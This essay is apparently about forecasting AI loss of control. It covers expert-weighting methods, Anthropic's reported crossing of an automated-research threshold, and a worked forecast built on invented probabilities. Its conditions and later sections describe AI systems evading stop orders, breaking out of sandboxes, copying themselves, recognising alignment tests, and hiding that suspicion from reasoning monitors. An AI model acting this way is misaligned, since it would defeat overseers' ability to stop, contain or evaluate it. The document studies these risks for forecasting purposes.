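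For each unknown quantity, experts commonly give three values: one with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and one with a 5% chance of being too low. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, about a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, describes two scores calculated from these values. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's pattern of misses would be if the stated chances were correct. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

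The three values divide the possible answers into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If there are q test questions, pᵢ are those expected shares and sᵢ are the shares that occur, the researchers calculate

2q × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The accuracy score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large, using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, an expert who has one true value outside the 90% ranges scores 0.68, if the others fall as evenly as possible. An expert with three outside scores 0.31, and one with six scores 0.002. Differences in informativeness are much smaller, so an expert with six misses gets almost no weight. Good experts can also score low through bad luck, since a perfectly calibrated expert would have three or more misses about 7% of the time.

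Ten questions are too few to measure calibration precisely. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but those comparisons favored the method. They used its own scores and scored the results on the same test questions that had determined the weights. A later analysis of 62 studies was fairer because it set the weights with some of the test questions and scored them on the rest. In *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, researchers who use the method present the result of this analysis as strong support for it.

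How the weights are set also matters. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts answering 20 related test questions, then scored their combined forecasts on 40 new questions from the same field. The basic weights reduced the penalty by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Optimizing the weights for the test questions put almost all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing on the new questions.

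These results show that performance on test questions can predict performance on similar questions. For permanent loss of control, the choice of test questions could determine how much weight each group of forecasters gets. Questions about AI test scores would have favoured the tournament's experts, questions about climate technology would have favoured its superforecasters, and all 38 questions together would have given the two groups similar weights.

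The tournament's median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.35% from the experts and 0.01% from the superforecasters. Weighting the two groups equally gives 0.18%. Raising the experts' weight to 80% gives 0.28%, while giving the superforecasters 95% gives 0.027%, nearly seven times lower than with equal weights. Discounting the experts that heavily would require very good evidence, and a tie on 38 questions isn't enough.

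## A worked forecast for 2030 and 2040 with evidence conditions set in advance

Nobody can score a forecast of permanent loss of control in time to learn much from the result, but a forecaster can decide in advance what evidence would change it. An evidence condition is an observation written down beforehand, with a threshold, a deadline and the change it will make to the forecast. This makes the evidence harder to explain away later. AI companies set similar conditions for their own safety decisions, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one.

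### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

The condition comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It concerns AI that automates research, and it can be met in two ways. Anthropic's models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or Anthropic might "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In this second case, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

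Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally give a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain. Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this. Some readers of an earlier version thought the threshold measured productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April. The two measures can differ widely. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that, in informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. The models themselves were improving about twice as fast as before.

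That second figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where R&D means research and development. METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

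Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Brinsa gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8 to account for uncertainty in the models' scores, and 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test tasks are. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate drops to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. A threshold of two is inside both ranges, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic had reached it.

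On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The filing does not contradict that statement, because it is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

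### Who judged, and what outsiders could check

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decisions about its risk reports. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

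A good reason to allow expectations is that safety decisions based on test scores come late, because by the time the scores show faster progress, the company has already done the research that caused it. But outsiders can check observations far more easily than expectations, and even the observations were open to dispute. In August, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the same report implied 1.97.

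METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

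Outside review can catch mistakes even when it doesn't change the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

How much the November news should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes because he had already expected rapid acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) He notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so Greenblatt had more reason to revise. Anyone who revised their forecast after METR's assessment on 5 November should have changed it little after the filing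 five days later, because both drew on much of the same evidence.

Anthropic's policy links the threshold to safety measures, such as recording and analysing all critical development work, and not to a probability of disaster. Forecasters have to supply that link themselves. The episode suggests some rules for doing so:

- Name who decides. The best judge has access to the evidence and gains nothing from either answer.
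- Copy out the measure and the baseline. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a link to the current version may not show what a threshold meant when the forecaster wrote the condition.
- Put the threshold well away from the current reading, so that measurement error is unlikely to cross it.
- Count what people have observed. A company's expectations can be a separate, weaker condition.
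- Decide what happens if the source stops publishing.
- Write down the new forecast for both a yes and a no, and check that the two average to the present forecast.

### An illustrative forecast

The probabilities in this example are invented to show the method and are not an estimate of the risk. The forecast is split by when AI fully automates AI research, which is a more specific version of the 2026 panel's split by speed of progress. Under Anthropic's first test, research is fully automated when AI could replace a leading company's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

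Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described AI that designs and develops its own successor without help, and added, "We are not there yet". Later, in November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. Christiano noted in September that OpenAI has predicted it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months.

| AI fully automates AI research | Probability | Loss of control by end of 2030 | Loss of control by end of 2040 | Adds to 2030 forecast | Adds to 2040 forecast |
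|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2028 | 35% | 10% | 20% | 3.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 2029 to 2035 | 35% | 0.5% | 12% | 0.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Later or never | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.03 points | 0.3 points |
| Total | 100% | | | 3.7% | 11.5% |

If automation comes by the end of 2028, at least two years remain before the 2030 deadline for AI to become much more capable and take control. Automation between 2029 and 2035 leaves little or no time before the 2030 deadline, but at least five years before the end of 2040. The risk for 2040 is lower in the 2029–2035 row than in the first row because people have longer to prepare and AI has less time to take control afterwards. The last row allows for a loss of control without full automation, for example because people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can't take power back.

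The two totals are consistent, implying a hazard of about 0.9% a year through 2030 and 0.8% a year in the 2030s. Scenarios with automation by the end of 2028 account for 94% of the probability in the 2030 forecast but only 61% in the 2040 forecast.

The conditional risks are much less certain than the table suggests. If they were all a tenth as large, the totals would be 0.4% by 2030 and 1% by 2040. If they were all three times as large, the totals would be 11% and 35%. These ranges show one person's uncertainty about how dangerous automated research is, with the timing held fixed. The low and high cases can't both be as likely as the central one, because the single forecast should be the probability-weighted mean of all three. Equal weights would raise the 2030 forecast from 3.7% to 5.1%. A forecaster could keep 3.7% by giving 40% probability to the low risks, 42% to the central ones and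 18% to the high ones.

Uncertainty about timing again matters mainly for 2030. If the probability of automation by the end of 2028 is 5% instead of 35%, and the other two rows split the rest in the same proportions as before, the forecasts become 0.8% by 2030 and 7.6% by 2040. If that probability is 70%, they become 7.1% and 16%.

### Six conditions

The table lists three conditions that would raise the forecast and three that would lower it. Their chances and effects are also invented. All six have a deadline of 31 December 2027, early enough for the results to be useful before 2030.

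| Condition | Source | Chance | 2030 forecast if yes / no | 2040 forecast if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raises the forecast** | | | | |
| 1. Anthropic's models improve at least four times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 | METR, or another evaluator with internal access | 35% | 8.1% / 1.4% | 17.4% / 8.3% |
| 2. Agents complete at least 90% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours | OpenAI | 45% | 5.2% / 2.5% | 13.5% / 9.9% |
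| 3. An AI system evades an order to stop and keeps running for at least 24 hours | The company or a government agency | 5% | 9.3% / 3.4% | 28.8% / 10.6% |
| **Lowers the forecast** | | | | |
| 4. Anthropic's models improve no faster than between March 2024 and October 2025 | Same as condition 1 | 10% | 0.8% / 4.0% | 7.6% / 11.9% |
| 5. Leading models break out of a test sandbox in under 0.3% of scenarios, counting only those where they show no suspicion of a test | UK AI Security Institute | 20% | 2.2% / 4.1% | 6.9% / 12.7% |
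| 6. Three leading companies each stop all frontier training and all their agents within five minutes in an unannounced drill | An outside inspector | 15% | 3.0% / 3.8% | 9.2% / 11.9% |

Conditions 1, 2 and 4 change the probability of early automation. The other three leave the timing unchanged and multiply all the conditional risks by 2.5 if an AI system evades a stop order, 0.6 if sandbox results are good, and 0.8 if drills succeed. Evidence about timing affects the 2030 forecast more than the 2040 one. Slow progress cuts the 2030 forecast by nearly four-fifths but the 2040 forecast by only a third, because automation may still come later. Good sandbox results cut both by 40%.

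Touzet and colleagues point out that capability test scores are inputs to a risk model and don't measure risk themselves. They recommend tracking indicators of control as well as of risk. A forecaster with only the first two conditions would have no way to respond if companies became much better at controlling their systems.

The current reading for conditions 1 and 4 is METR's factor of about two. The threshold of four is above the range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's index, and the threshold of one is just below it. If no evaluator gets access again, the conditions use the public Epoch Capabilities Index with the same multiples. It is a poorer measure because it leaves out models that companies use only internally.

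OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) provides the reading for condition 2. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of this length unaided, up from 23% in March. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.85 in those seven months. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the success rate would reach about 86% by November 2027, so a threshold of 90% requires somewhat faster progress than that.

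A success rate can't exceed 100%, so this measure will become less informative as it approaches that limit. This problem is now common. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for research are also getting harder to measure. The average can also hide weak spots. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code that serves models, and full automation requires both.

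For conditions 3 and 6, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is encouraging, but it is the company's account of its own system and doesn't show what would happen if an agent had already copied itself elsewhere. An outside inspector could test that by planting a harmless copy and seeing whether the company finds it.

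Two results bear on condition 5. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to isolate a model), Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). But in another test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

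### Condition 1 in full

The forecaster gives a 35% chance that an evaluator will find a fourfold pace by the end of 2027. If that happens, the probability that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 rises from 35% to 80%. The averaging rule then determines the probability if it does not happen:

35% = 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × (probability after a no)

This gives 10.8%. The next step is the risk if automation comes after 2028 or never. Weighting the other two rows of the forecast by their probabilities gives an average risk of 0.32% by 2030. The new forecasts for 2030 are

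after a yes: 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 0.32% = 8.1%

after a no: 0.108 × 10% + 0.892 × 0.32% = 1.36%

They average 3.7% when weighted by their chances, so writing down the condition has not changed the forecast. The same steps for 2040 give 17.4% and 8.3%, with a weighted average of 11.5%.

A fourfold pace would be strong evidence of early automation but much weaker evidence of losing control. By the forecaster's numbers, the chance of seeing that pace is 80% if early automation is coming and 10.8% if not, a likelihood ratio of 7.4. For loss of control by 2030, the ratio is only 2.3, because even if automation comes early, people have a 90% chance of keeping control until then.

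A no is the more likely result, and it would cut the 2030 forecast by nearly two-thirds. Many forecasters will find that hard to accept, especially if the evaluator reports a factor of 3.8. They would be partly right, because 1.36% is an average over every result below four, and a near miss should leave the forecast higher than a result showing that progress had collapsed. Forecasters can allow for this by setting several bands in advance. Combining conditions 1 and 4 already gives three: 0.8% if the pace is at or below its old level, 1.5% if it is between one and four times that level, and 8.1% if it is higher. A further threshold at three times the old level would split the wide middle band.

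### Overlapping evidence

If conditions 1 and 2 both come true, the forecaster can't multiply their likelihood ratios. For loss of control by 2030, the ratios are 2.3 and 1.4, and multiplying them would raise the forecast from 3.7% to 11.0%. That is too high, because the forecaster gives loss of control only a 10% chance even if early automation is certain.

Both conditions are evidence about the date of automation, so the probability to revise is the chance of automation by the end of 2028. If the two results are independent once the date is known, they raise that chance to 88% and the 2030 forecast to 8.9%. They are probably not fully independent, because if models are improving at four times the old pace, agents will probably pass 90% on short research tasks whether or not full automation is close. If the first result fully predicts the second, the second adds no information and the forecast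 stays at 8.1%.

The safest approach is to write a forecast for each combination of answers that matters, as the superforecasters did when they chained their questions in the conditional tree. Six yes-or-no conditions have 64 combinations, too many to think through, so the forecaster can group conditions by what they are evidence about, consider the combinations within each group, and then combine the groups.

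It is easy to forget that the forecast should change even if none of the six conditions has come true by the end of 2027. In that case, progress is in the middle band, no AI system has evaded a stop order, and the sandbox results and drills have not met their thresholds. The example gives this combination roughly a one-in-five chance. If the three conditions about control are independent of the rest, the 2030 forecast should fall from 3.7% to between 1.0% and 1.5%, depending on how much the first two conditions overlap.

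### Tests that models recognise

Without its restriction, condition 5 would be worthless if a model behaved well only when it suspected a test. The current readings show how large the problem could be. Suppose Mythos 5.2 had suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios too, and had never broken out in any of those. To reach the overall break-out rate of 3.1%, it would have had to break out in 78% of the remaining scenarios, which it took to be real.

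This is a worst case. The 96% comes from a different test, run on a pre-release version, and a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it is. Models may also behave just as well when they think a situation is real. But the 3.1% figure doesn't show whether they do, so the condition counts only scenarios in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test.

That restriction makes the test much larger. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, the institute would need about 1,000 scenarios that the model does not recognise as tests, with no break-outs. If only 4% of scenarios qualify, it would have to run about 25,000. More realistic tests would reduce that number, as would records of models' ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise.

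A fall in visible suspicion of being tested could also be misleading. Evaluators usually detect suspicion by reading a model's reasoning, so a model that had learned to leave such thoughts out would appear to suspect nothing. Before counting condition 5 as met, the forecaster could require evaluators to tell some models that they are being tested and check whether their behaviour improves. A large improvement would show that models behave differently when they know they are being tested, whatever their written reasoning contains.

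### Events nobody listed

Few people writing evidence conditions at the start of 2026 would have listed anything like the Hugging Face break-in. A forecaster who revises only for listed events would have had to ignore it, which would be unreasonable. But unlisted events are also the easiest to interpret in ways that suit the forecaster's existing views, because the forecaster decides what they mean after they happen.

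The forecaster can still keep some of the discipline of a written condition by estimating how likely such an event would have been if loss of control were coming, and how likely if it were not, and writing down both estimates before reading other people's reactions.

The forecast should allow for surprises from the start. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unlisted event will double the 2030 forecast to 7.4% by the end of 2027. By the averaging rule, the forecast should fall to 3.3% if no such event occurs by then. The forecaster can also set aside some probability for good surprises, such as a method that reliably identifies a model's goals.

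The conditions will sometimes need changing, because companies retire tests and evaluators lose access. The forecaster should date each change, keep the old wording and record the forecast under both versions. If OpenAI replaced its two-to-four-hour tasks with harder ones and success fell from 85% to 50%, the old condition would resolve no, even though the agents had not become worse. Readers could then tell whether a later fall in the forecast came from news about AI or from a change in the test.
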